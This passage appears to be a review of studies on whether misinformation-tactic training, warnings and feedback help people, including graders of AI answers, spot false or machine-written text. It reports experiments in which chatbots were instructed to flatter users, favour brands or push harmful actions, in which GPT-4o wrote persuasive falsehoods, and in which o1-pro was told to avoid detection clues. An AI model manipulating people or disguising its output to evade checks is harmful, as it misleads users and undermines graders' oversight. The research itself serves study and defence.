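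The choice of test items can also make training look better than it is. Familiar true items can do this, as the wall headline shows. So can a test in which the false items use the taught techniques and the true items don't. Someone who has learned to recognise the techniques will then separate the two groups well, even if the techniques are a poor guide to truth elsewhere. Combining many trials makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias that the trials share.

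Van der Linden, who co-developed *Bad News*, also co-wrote the favourable reanalysis. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, who wrote three of the critical papers between them, were developing a rival form of training. But the results don't divide neatly between these two groups. The Canadian teams belonged to neither group and found no gain, and the rival training failed in its inventors' own trial. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), whose team included both developers of *Bad News*, found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that a sister game lowered trust in true and false posts almost equally.

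### The Indian trial and its rerun

The Indian trial is the main exception among the game studies. Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 adults, whose discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations in the ROC reanalysis. Participants rated one set of headlines before playing *Bad News* and another afterwards. Everyone saw the two sets in the same order, so the improvement might have come from the second set being easier.

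Seabrooke and colleagues reran the design in 2024 with 150 Indian participants and registered their plan in advance. About half saw the sets in the original order and the rest in reverse. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and response bias didn't change significantly either.

This result casts doubt on the original gain without explaining it. If the second set had been easier, people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved and the others should have got worse. Neither group's discrimination changed significantly. Seabrooke and colleagues call their study an extension rather than a direct replication because the headlines were older by then and they recruited people online, whereas Iyengar's team had recruited through Indian universities. Each test contained only two true headlines, so one odd headline could substantially affect the result.

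### Naming a tactic and judging truth

*Inoculation and Accuracy Prompting Increase Accuracy Discernment in Combination but Not Alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 participants. Training on emotional manipulation made people better at recognising it, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether a claim is true.

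Recognising persuasion in a headline, as in an AI answer, differs from judging whether it is true. Someone who judges truth by emotional tone will reject a frightening headline about a real flood and accept a made-up statistic in calm language.

Some trials of tactic training don't separate spotting manipulation from judging truth. In the *Go Viral!* trials, for example, participants rated how manipulative a post was. A player who calls a true but alarming post manipulative may be correct, so the ratings are hard to use as evidence of how well people judge truth.

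Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why learning the techniques might not help people judge truth. First, *Bad News* teaches little about how to recognise true news. Second, some of its techniques also appear in true news, since reputable newspapers can be highly polarised too. Third, people may judge headlines partly by an intuition they can't put into words. In one study, participants said they were guessing or using intuition on most headlines, but still did better than chance. Learning explicit rules doesn't necessarily improve that intuition, and might distract from it.

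Graders already have to say whether an answer is correct, which may have some of the same effect as an accuracy prompt. Tactic training could therefore help them more than it helps someone scrolling through the news. The Canadian replications are some evidence against this, because their participants also had to rate truth or accuracy and the game did not improve their discrimination.

### What feedback adds

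Leder and colleagues tested whether people learn more from a game if they then practise on a few posts and find out which ones they got wrong. In their first experiment, 191 people played *Bad News*, and about half of them then received feedback on 12 new posts. A week later, everyone rated the posts they had seen before the game, which had not been part of the feedback. Compared with people who had only played the game, those who received feedback had become more trusting of true posts and less trusting of false ones.

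The feedback in that experiment told people both whether a post was real and which technique it used. A second experiment, with just over 300 British participants, separated the two. One group learned only whether their ratings were right. Another also had to name the technique in each post and could read about it again. A week later, both groups rated true posts as more reliable than people who had only played the game did. But only the first group clearly rated false posts as less reliable, and it did significantly better on them than the second.

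Extra practice at naming techniques seems to have made people worse at rejecting falsehoods. Leder and colleagues suggest that the added information distracted people, or that people focused on guessing the technique and neglected the reliability rating. Either could happen to a grader with three minutes per answer and a list of tactics to look for.

The other four experiments took place inside the live games. One used *Harmony Square*, in which the player runs a disinformation campaign in a peaceful town. The table shows how average ratings on the seven-point scale changed from before the game to after it. The last column shows the change in the discernment gap.

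| Game | Feedback | False posts | True posts | Discernment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | No | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| *Harmony Square* | Yes | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| *Bad News* | No | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| *Bad News* | Yes | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Without feedback, players lost trust in both true and false posts. With feedback, they gained trust in true posts and lost less trust in false ones. Most of the improvement in the gap between trust in true and false posts therefore came from true posts. For people grading AI answers, this would mean rejecting fewer correct answers, which is useful, but tactic training is supposed to stop them from approving wrong ones.

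Part of the change may just be a shift in bias the other way, towards trusting everything more. When players called a real headline misleading, the game warned them against being too sceptical and told them that "sometimes a headline is just a headline", which could have this effect. Leder and colleagues used ROC analysis and found that players did get significantly better at telling real headlines from misleading ones in three of the four live experiments, by 0.39 standard deviations in *Harmony Square* but by only 0.06 and 0.19 in *Bad News*. In the fourth, also with *Bad News*, the gain was 0.06 and not significant.

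These live experiments did not randomly assign players to feedback. The researchers switched the exercise on and off for weeks at a time, so different kinds of people may have played in each period. Also, none of the six experiments had a group that received feedback without playing a game, so the feedback might have worked just as well without any lesson on tactics.

Leder and colleagues also argue that critics exaggerate the harm from extra suspicion. Someone who lowers their rating of a true headline from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still considers it reliable. This is a fair point about news readers, and it partly applies to graders, because a small loss of confidence changes a verdict only when the answer was already close to the grader's threshold. But a grader who works through thousands of answers will meet many that are close, and each correct answer that falls below the threshold is recorded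 as wrong in the training data.

### Practice on examples without a lesson on tactics

Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke tested training that left out the tactics. They used inductive learning, in which people sort mixed examples into two categories and are told after each guess whether they were right. Researchers had previously used this method to teach people to distinguish bird species and painters' styles. They hoped people would pick up whatever separates true from false headlines, even if they couldn't describe it.

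The researchers randomly assigned 282 Americans to four groups. One group practised on 21 true and 21 false headlines. A second group did the same exercise with badges, a progress bar and some dialogue. A third played *Bad News*, and a fourth had no training. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines that had circulated on social media, half of them true.

The average AUC was 0.79 with no training, plain practice or *Bad News*, and 0.81 with the more game-like version of the practice. The data were about 38 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. In a separate analysis of individual headlines, practice seemed to lower trust in false ones, but the differences from *Bad News* were only marginally significant.

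The practice groups may have been at a disadvantage because the practice headlines showed their sources and the test headlines did not. Anyone who had learned to trust the BBC and distrust obscure websites could not use that knowledge in the test. People also got worse during practice, perhaps because they grew tired or because the later headlines were harder, since everyone saw the three blocks in the same order. The trial therefore shows that 42 headlines with feedback were not enough here, but it doesn't rule out learning from examples.

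Leder and colleagues had more success with far fewer practice headlines, perhaps partly because many of the false posts in their test showed techniques that players had just learned. In the inductive-learning trial, the researchers took false headlines from the internet without choosing them to match any technique, so the practice and test headlines may not have shared a useful feature.

### From these test items to a tactic-free wrong answer

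A typical false item in the *Bad News* trials claims that "a small group of rich bankers" is manipulating the price of Bitcoin. Its writers meant it as an example of the game's conspiracy technique. In several trials, every false item illustrates a technique in this way, so coverage, as used in the earlier calculations, is 100%. These trials show what training can do at the easiest degree of transfer, where people always have a familiar tactic to recognise and only the content is new.

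Even under these conditions, playing the game without feedback improved discrimination only slightly, if at all, in most trials. The inductive-learning trial is closer to a tactic-free wrong answer because nobody selected its false headlines to fit the course. In that trial, people who had played *Bad News* did no better than people without training. One of the live experiments by Leder and colleagues replaced the posts written around the game's techniques with a general test of true and false headlines. Even with feedback, the gain in AUC was small and not statistically significant.

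A false headline that actually circulated may contain a familiar tactic, and readers can often judge it by whether it fits what they know about the world. A grader who doesn't know astronomy has neither clue when judging the faulty calculation about Venus. Training could help that grader only by prompting extra checking. These trials mainly measured how people rated short posts, so they provide little evidence about whether trained people check more.

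## Tactic training tested on falsehoods written by language models

People wrote most of the false headlines in the trials of *Bad News* and similar games. Some newer experiments use falsehoods written by language models, which makes them somewhat closer to grading AI answers. The one most like tactic training, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), taught American adults a list of persuasion strategies and then asked them to rate how believable short claims were. Some of the claims were true, and the rest were falsehoods generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

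### A course drawn from 214,646 claims

The developers of *Bad News* chose its six techniques themselves. Guo and colleagues instead tried to measure which strategies questionable claims use most. They collected 214,646 claims in 51 languages that 236 organisations had fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024. GPT-4o listed up to five tactics for each claim, which produced about 28,000 different labels. Two researchers merged these into 48 strategies, most of which the team then sorted into 13 groups. The percentages show how many of the claims use each group, and one claim can use several:

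- Six groups concern social influence: authority (65.2%), commitment and consistency (26.6%), social proof (20.9%), unity (7.1%), scarcity (5.3%) and liking (5.3%).
- Three concern the handling of information: manipulating it (33.6%), hiding it (18.1%) and fabricating it (12.4%).
- Four concern emotion: emotional appeal (64.7%), appeal to fear (30.0%), vivid imagery (11.0%) and conspiracy theory (5.5%).

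Some groups include more than their names suggest. Commitment and consistency, which exploits people's wish to stick to what they already believe, includes cherry-picking and the false dilemma. Authority includes citing a respected source for something false, so the course covers more than *Bad News* does. In principle, it covers two of the wrong answers about Venus, the one with the invented NASA analysis and the one with selected distances, although neither fault is visible in the text.

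The 13 groups together cover more than 99.9% of the claims. The error ratio also depends on how often correct statements use the same strategies, which the percentages can't show because fact-checkers rated only 4.3% of the collection as true. For example, about two thirds of the claims appeal to authority, but any correct answer that cites a good source does too.

Guo and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by adding a reminder that a persuasion strategy "tells you how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true". They randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions:

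1. no briefing
2. the reminder alone
3. an accuracy prompt
4. a strategy briefing, which explained the 13 groups, how common each is and which ones tend to appear together or apart, followed by three practice claims in which participants marked the strategies and received feedback
5. the full briefing, which combined the strategy briefing with the reminder

The material on combinations may have been hard to use, because 31 of the 33 pairs of groups it covered appear together less often than chance would predict.

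### What the briefings did for people

The results come from 749 participants, who each rated seven true and 13 false claims on a scale of 1 to 7. The claims were about recent events such as the Paris Olympics and a bridge collapse in Baltimore. Participants also explained each rating and said how familiar they had been with the topic. The table shows their results next to those of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that received versions of the same briefings.

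| Briefing | People: discernment gap | People: AUC | GPT-4o-mini: discernment gap | GPT-4o-mini: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Reminder alone | 1.96 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy prompt | 2.17 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Strategy briefing | 2.15 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 0.82 |
| Full briefing | 2.28 | 0.80 | 2.06 | 0.81 |

The full briefing widened people's discernment gap, the main outcome, by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39 after correction for multiple tests). The difference between the full briefing and the reminder alone was not significant either.

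The AUC, a secondary measure, rose from 0.76 to 0.80. This difference was nominally significant (p = 0.047), but Guo and colleagues call it unstable. Three people had used made-up identities to enter the survey through a leaked link. Excluding them was reasonable, but including them raises the p-value to 0.20.

The gain would be useful if it is real. Assuming bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, and an AUC of 0.80 to about 1.2. With that increase, the hypothetical grader from the earlier example, who approved 50% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones, could approve only about 42% of wrong answers while still rejecting 16% of correct ones.

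The result for true claims is better supported. Average belief in them was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five conditions, and a statistical test indicated that the full briefing probably hadn't lowered it by more than about 0.2 standard deviations. In the Canadian replications of *Bad News*, by contrast, players lost almost as much trust in true tweets as in false ones. In Guo and colleagues' study, the strategy briefing left belief in true claims unchanged even without the reminder.

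It isn't clear that participants were recognising tactics. With the full briefing, only 4.1% of their explanations for ratings of false claims named a taught strategy, compared with 1.3% without a briefing. They may have used the lesson without mentioning it, or the briefing may have made them take more care. Participants who received it spent a median of 33 minutes on the whole study, compared with 26 minutes for those without a briefing. Testing an equally long briefing on another topic would help to separate these two possibilities.

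About 15% of the people assigned to the two strategy briefings dropped out, compared with 8% in the other conditions. Most of them left while still reading the briefing, so those who stayed may have been more patient. Guo and colleagues calculated that, allowing for this difference in dropout, the gain could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.43 points, so dropout can't explain the whole estimate. But once they added sampling error, the range included zero. An employer can make graders finish a course, but the trial didn't measure how much those who would rather quit would learn from it.

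### Whether tactics can stand in for missing facts

The full briefing seemed to help mainly with unfamiliar claims. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on claims whose topic participants rated 1 or 2 out of 5 for familiarity, compared with 0.04 on more familiar ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that people rely more on strategy cues when they lack the facts to judge a claim directly. An accuracy prompt, which provides no new cues, widened the gap on unfamiliar claims by only 0.07.

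Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals from 0.03 to 0.80 for unfamiliar claims and from −0.43 to 0.50 for familiar ones, which weakens what would otherwise be an encouraging result for graders. The registered test of whether familiarity mattered gave p = 0.0004, but it compared all five conditions at once, so it doesn't show that familiarity changed the effect of the full briefing in particular. The direct comparison between the full briefing and the accuracy prompt on unfamiliar claims was borderline (p = 0.050).

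Participants also rated their own familiarity with the topics after the briefing. A lesson on misinformation might make people less sure that they know a topic, which would change which claims count as unfamiliar. Average familiarity was similar in all five conditions, so this probably had little effect. Being familiar with a topic is also different from knowing whether a claim about it is true, and the trial didn't test people who knew the facts.

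A bigger difficulty for grading is that the true and false claims came from different sources. The researchers compiled the true claims from news outlets, official pages and reference works, and checked half of them against Wikipedia. One true claim gives the length of the Olympic opening parade as about six kilometres. GPT-4o wrote the false claims, and for four fifths of the full set its instructions included a list of persuasion strategies. Participants who learned to notice persuasive writing could therefore have told many true and false claims apart by style.

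That skill is useful against propaganda. But when people grade AI answers, the same model writes both the correct and the wrong ones, probably in much the same style. So the way Guo and colleagues generated the claims probably made strategy cues more useful than they would be in grading.

The trial therefore mainly tests the third degree of transfer, to machine-written falsehoods that use taught tactics. The remaining fifth of the false claims might be closer to ordinary AI errors, because GPT-4o wrote them without a list of strategies. But the results for people combine all the false claims, so they don't show whether the briefing helped with that fifth. The claims were also much shorter than what Wen and colleagues' graders had to read, since GPT-4o was asked for seven to 25 words.

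### The same briefings for a language model

The full briefing widened GPT-4o-mini's discernment gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the estimate for people. The model simulated 50 American adults, each with a profile based on a real person's survey answers, and rated claims about events that happened after its training data ended.

However, the model had more room to improve. Its gap after the full briefing was about the same as that of people who had no briefing, although its AUC was higher. All 50 simulated adults were the same model, so the narrow error margins don't show how well the briefing would work on other models.

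The results differed for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Guo and colleagues scored on false claims for which it reported having no factual basis. The strategy briefing without the reminder that true claims also use these tactics made it worse at separating true claims from false ones, narrowing its gap from 0.88 to 0.44 points. It became more suspicious of true claims but no more suspicious of false ones. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96.

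Similarly, Pennycook and colleagues found that a lesson on emotional manipulation helped only when combined with an accuracy prompt. But Guo and colleagues' human participants did not do significantly better with the full briefing than with the strategy briefing alone. The reminder takes only a few sentences, so a developer briefing graders has little reason to leave it out, but its benefit for people remains unproven.

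### Giving the strategies to the writer of the falsehoods

A list of effective persuasion strategies could also help someone write more convincing falsehoods. To test this, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims about 20 events, with five levels of help. The model received only a short description of the event at the lowest level, and also received lists of strategies, their frequencies and the combinations they tend to appear in at the higher levels. A panel of 100 simulated adults, again played by GPT-4o-mini, rated the claims.

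The help made the claims somewhat more believable. Without a briefing, the panel rated the unassisted claims 2.68 out of 7 on average and the most believable assisted claims 2.94. Fact-checked claims that had actually circulated about the same events scored 3.13. With the full briefing, the panel rated those most believable assisted claims 0.32 points lower than it had rated the unassisted ones without a briefing, so the briefing more than cancelled the advantage that the same knowledge gave the writer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results as the judge.

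This test used only false claims, so it can't show whether the briefing improved judgement or only increased suspicion. The judges were also simulated, because the researchers didn't think it appropriate to show people so much deliberately persuasive false material. The briefing had helped real people much less than simulated ones, so the result may not hold for human graders.

GPT-4o received fixed instructions and no feedback on how the judges rated its claims, so the test also differs from training a model on its graders' approval. The instructions encouraged GPT-4o to use the same strategies that the briefing teaches judges to notice. The test therefore belongs at the third degree of transfer, although its adversarial design makes it look like the fifth.

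### Warning people about AI as a source

A lesson can explain why text from an AI model is unreliable instead of teaching tactics. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried this in two experiments with 1,223 Americans, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Participants read a misleading article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject and their general trust in AI-generated information.

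In the first experiment, one group read a 174-word warning before the article that AI tools can reproduce human biases and can't distinguish accurate from inaccurate information. The warning lowered people's trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had seen no warning. The data were almost six times more likely if the warning had no effect on this influence than if it had one. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes didn't help either. Naming ChatGPT rather than a human as the article's author also made no significant difference.

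The second experiment came closer to tactic training. This time the article contained seven arguments that relied on fabricated evidence. In one, an invented professor reported that tax incentives for technology startups had increased innovation by 30%. Before reading the article, people saw a longer warning that AI tools can make up statistics, quotations and studies and attach them to real or fake experts. The warning did not significantly reduce the article's influence (p = 0.07). The estimated reduction was 0.25 standard deviations, so the warning may have helped a little.

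Debunking the article afterwards did reduce its influence, by 0.36 standard deviations. The debunking was a 77-word note which said that a fact-check had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. But the difference between the effects of the debunking and the warning was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that debunking works better. The article had no detectable influence only when readers received both.

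Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning made people warier, but that they didn't know enough about economics to find the flaws. A grader faced with the invented NASA analysis has the same difficulty. Debunking supplies the missing knowledge, but it requires someone who already knows that the answer is wrong, which leaves little for the grader to do.

Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) had more success discrediting human and media sources, for example by pointing out a conflict of interest, in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*. Such information can help readers choose between sources. But a grader already knows that a model wrote every answer, including the correct ones, so a general distrust of AI is no reason to reject one answer rather than another.

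A follow-up experiment with 400 participants, *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, had better results. One group read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and a second group read it and also completed an educational activity. Participants then read a misleading AI-generated article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Both forms of preparation lowered trust in AI and reduced the article's influence on beliefs. The effects were larger with the activity, but neither version removed the article's influence completely.

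It is unclear why a written explanation worked here but not in the two earlier experiments. The topic may have been easier to doubt, or the earlier experiments may have missed a small effect. The comparison article was neutral, so the follow-up doesn't show whether the explanation would also have made readers more doubtful of an accurate AI article about sunscreen.

Spearing and colleagues' second experiment belongs at the third degree because its warning named a trick that the machine-written article then used. Their first experiment is more informative about the fourth degree, wrong answers that use no tactics. Its article did use persuasion, but the warning gave readers little to look for in the text, so it could work only by making them warier. The warning did not reduce the article's influence.

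### Lessons on how models work

Fan and colleagues tested a lesson on how companies train language models. Participants played the part of a model by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and then choosing the response that a reward model would score highest. The lesson also showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then faced one of three situations, in which an AI agent asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried to get money for no good reason, or recommended hotels while labelling certain ones as "Featured".

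The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the lesson than after the video (p = 0.045). If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the lesson group would have been. The 95% interval ran from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true effect could be very small. Trust in AI fell in both groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

It is also unclear whether resisting persuasion was the better choice. The trained group was less likely to give in to the dubious request for money, but also less likely to donate to a real charity. Among people who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity on average and less to the dubious agent. This might mean they distinguished between the two requests, but the lesson may also have changed who paid, which makes the averages hard to compare.

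The lesson covered a few tactics that the agents could then use, so the study is partly at the third degree of transfer. But deciding to keep one's money isn't the same as judging whether an answer is correct.

### A briefing compared with warnings during the conversation

A lesson given in advance has to be remembered at the right moment. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared such a lesson with warnings that appeared while people were talking to a chatbot. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation on social media. At ten points in these conversations, the chatbot had instructions to use one of five manipulative patterns:

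- flattering the user
- favouring a brand
- claiming human memories or feelings
- slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something harmful

For example, the chatbot described one of two hotels more warmly, although that hotel cost more and had lower ratings. Participants could check using the links provided for both hotels.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. Two groups read definitions of the patterns beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. For two other groups, a cartoon dog barked whenever a second AI model monitoring the conversation detected a pattern. One group could dismiss this warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. The fifth group had no help and followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations.

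Only the dismissible warnings significantly reduced this figure, to 53.7%. People who had to write a reply followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the group without help. Neither briefing significantly reduced the figure. With about 30 people per group, however, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Few participants explicitly recognised the patterns. They could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the median participant flagged none even in the groups that had just read the definitions. Participants flagged only 4% of the messages that used flattery. The dismissible warnings changed what people did without significantly increasing how often they flagged messages. A trial that measures only how well people name tactics could therefore miss a useful effect, or find an improvement in naming that doesn't change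 people's decisions.

The chatbot used exactly the patterns the briefings described, which made the test easy in one respect. This is again the third degree of transfer, and even there Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from teaching people in advance. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they don't show whether warned participants also rejected good advice.

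The result suggests that a warning beside a suspicious answer may help graders more than earlier training does. But the monitoring model looked for the same five patterns and didn't check the chatbot's claims against outside sources, so it would have no basis for flagging the faulty calculation of the distance to Venus.

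## Why recognising machine-written text is not recognising a wrong answer

People can learn to recognise text that a language model wrote, but whether that text is correct is a separate question.

Graders usually judge answers that all come from a model, so they can't use signs of machine writing to pick out the wrong ones. An answer may use the word "crucial" and list exactly three reasons whether or not it is correct.

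If people wrote some of the answers, knowing which ones a model wrote can help a grader catch wrong answers, but only to the extent that the model is wrong more often than the people. Suppose a grader sees 100 answers by people and 100 by a model, recognises and rejects all the model's answers, and approves the rest. The grader will judge more than half of the answers correctly only if the model gave more wrong answers than the people did.

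| Wrong answers, people | Wrong answers, model | False approval rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 20% | 33% | 47% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 67% | 53% | −0.50 |

Even with perfect recognition, this grader has a d′ of only 0.50 when the model is wrong twice as often as people, compared with 0.99 for the untrained grader in the earlier example. When the model is wrong less often than people, the grader does worse than guessing. A sensible grader would treat authorship as one hint among several, but it still helps little if the model and people have similar error rates.

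Style could also help if a model wrote differently when it was wrong, as people often do when they lie. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with software that classifies text by style. The researchers had Grover, a language model trained on news, answer questions about CNN articles, and labelled its answers true or false. The classifier could reliably tell that a machine had written a sentence, but it separated true from false answers with only 71% accuracy, even after training on labelled examples. When the researchers reversed the meaning of two statements in a newspaper article by adding or deleting a "not", its accuracy was 53%.

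So in one of these tests, style helped somewhat in telling whether a text was true, though much less than in telling who or what wrote it. The researchers also gave the question-answering test to two volunteers, who did better with access to outside sources. Two people are too few to show how much this helps, but looking things up at least checks the claim itself.

### Short lessons and longer practice

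In the main training studies, people judged whether a human or a machine wrote a text, not whether it was true, so the task was less like grading answers than the task in the trials on false claims. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) used stories, news articles and recipes, cut to a little over 100 words. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged five texts each. Without training, they were right 58% of the time about GPT-2, an older model, but only 50% of the time about GPT-3, which is no better than chance.

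The researchers then tried three short lessons on GPT-3 text, each with 390 new people:

- **Instructions** told people to look for repetition and factual errors and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. Accuracy was 52%.
- **Examples** gave people three practice texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess. Accuracy was 55%.
- **Comparison** showed the same practice texts beside texts from the other source that began in the same way. Accuracy was 53%.

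Only the training with examples produced a significant gain, and the gain was not significant when stories, news and recipes were considered separately. People trained with examples recognised about 50% of the machine texts, while untrained people recognised 36%. But the reported rates imply that the trained people also called about 39% of the human texts machine-written, up from 35%, so they had become somewhat more suspicious. They marked about 65% of their verdicts as definite, up from 50%, so their confidence rose more than their accuracy.

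Agreement between evaluators also stayed low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, never exceeded 0.11. Evaluators often cited the same feature, such as formal language or spelling mistakes, as evidence for opposite conclusions. One evaluator, reading a story written by GPT-3, thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son.

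The examples changed what people paid attention to. Half of the comments that Clark and colleagues sampled after this lesson were about the content of the text, compared with a quarter without training. That change would be useful in a grader, but here it didn't reliably improve people's verdicts.

In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) gave people much more practice, mostly on GPT-2 text. Students on an artificial intelligence course read passages one sentence at a time and guessed where a person's text ended and a model's continuation began. The game revealed the answer after every round, but students who received the same course credit whatever their score did not improve. Students in another section, who earned credit for points and had a detailed guide to machine-written text, did improve. The researchers didn't randomly assign students to these conditions, and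 the same students had both the guide and the incentive, so it isn't clear which of the two helped.

Players of this game could sometimes identify the machine by a mistake. If a recipe says to mix in cream but the ingredients include none, a model probably wrote that step. Recognising the author is almost the same skill as recognising an error here, but the player finds the error first and infers the author from it. A grader who has found the error already has a reason to reject the answer and gains nothing from knowing who wrote it.

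### What immediate feedback changed

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had clearer success with feedback in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. A person had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4o the other. They randomly assigned participants either to learn the right answer after each pair or to see only their overall results at the end.

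Participants with immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group showed no significant improvement. They had to find useful cues themselves.

Feedback also improved calibration, meaning how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but participants without feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, and in those cases they were right less than half the time. Participants with feedback were usually right when they felt very sure.

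This may be because many participants began with wrong beliefs about AI text. They expected it to be stiff and formal, and assumed that the more readable passage in a pair was the human one, but they found the human passage more readable in only about 30% of pairs. Feedback weakened both assumptions. Learning to drop a bad cue is also useful for graders, who may wrongly trust a confident tone or a long list of references.

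However, participants in this experiment could score perfectly without noticing any false statements. The researchers told GPT-4o that the text "does not need to be factually correct" as long as it fitted stylistically.

### People who are already good at it

Some people recognise AI text very well without any training from researchers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 newspaper and magazine articles and had language models write another 150 with the same titles. Five expert readers judged all 300. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one article, although the researchers never told them which of their answers were right.

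Four other readers, who didn't use language models for writing, flagged about as many human articles as machine articles. They were nearly as confident as the experts. One of them used AI models every day for other tasks.

Using AI for writing doesn't guarantee the skill either. The first expert stood out in a pilot test, and the researchers then recruited ten more people who often used language models and had experience editing AI-generated text. Only four of the ten passed both screening tests. The second test used the same 60 articles as the first experiment, so the experts' results on those articles partly reflect how they were selected. Their results on the other 240 articles are better evidence, and the experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of those too.

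In their explanations, the experts mentioned vocabulary most often (53%), followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%) and originality (24%). They knew which words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the other readers suspected any fancy word. One expert noticed the names that models give to invented people. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles.

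Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy, because it didn't seem to be an important cue for their readers. Checking quotations comes closer to grading. About 22% of explanations mentioned quotations, for instance because every expert in an article spoke in the same voice. A reader with this skill might have doubted the quotations in the wrong answer about open-access journals. But a model can also add an invented quotation to a correct answer, so the grader would still have to check the answer itself.

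### Why the results differ

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, concludes from earlier research that some readers seem better than others at detecting AI text. The tasks in that research also differed in ways that affect the scores.

Newer models aren't necessarily harder to recognise. GPT-4o writes more fluently than GPT-3, but it may also have more stock habits that regular users learn to spot. Russell's team gave it a title and let it write in its usual style. Milička's team gave it 500 words of a person's text to continue in the same style, which probably hid some of those habits. Milička's participants also judged only about 100 words. Russell's readers saw whole articles and typically spent five to eight minutes on each, including the time to write an explanation.

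The amount of practice differed even more. Clark's participants had at most three practice rounds and Milička's had 17 pairs, whereas the experts had worked with AI text for much longer. That work may have given them informal feedback, since they knew which text came from a model. Milička's team found no link between how often people used AI and how well they did, possibly because the team asked about use in general, which includes many activities that don't involve reading AI prose closely.

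The percentages aren't directly comparable either, because choosing between two texts is easier than judging one alone. Under the bell-curve model used for d′, 65% correct on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts. The Czech feedback group therefore did better than Clark's trained evaluators, but by less than the difference in raw percentages.

### Whether the skill carries over to another model

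Clark and Milička each tested people on text from the model those people had practised on. Russell's experiments are more informative about transfer, because the experts later read articles by other models and articles altered to escape detection. Each table cell gives the percentage of machine articles flagged, followed by the percentage of human articles wrongly flagged.

| Text | Majority of five | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
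|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100, 0 | 97, 0 | 87, 7 | 90, 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, 0 | 80, 30 | 100, 0 | 97, 13 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100, 0 | 87, 10 | 93, 0 | 100, 10 |
| o1-pro | 97, 0 | 90, 10 | 17, 0 | 100, 0 |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 100, 0 | 87, 10 | 0, 3 | 100, 0 |

As a group, the experts recognised every kind of text almost perfectly. The last row shows the hardest test, because the researchers had turned the experts' clues into a guide and told o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to avoid them. Its text still had some signs, such as more frequent use of titles like "Dr." than in human writing.

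Individual experts did not always stay accurate from one batch of articles to the next. Expert 2, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Expert 3 never mentioned formality when explaining verdicts on the Claude and paraphrased articles. But o1-pro often used contractions and slang, which Expert 3 took as signs of a human writer. Expert 3 missed 25 of the 30 o1-pro articles, and then all 30 in the humanised batch. The majority stayed accurate because the experts relied on different clues, a protection that a grader working alone doesn't have.

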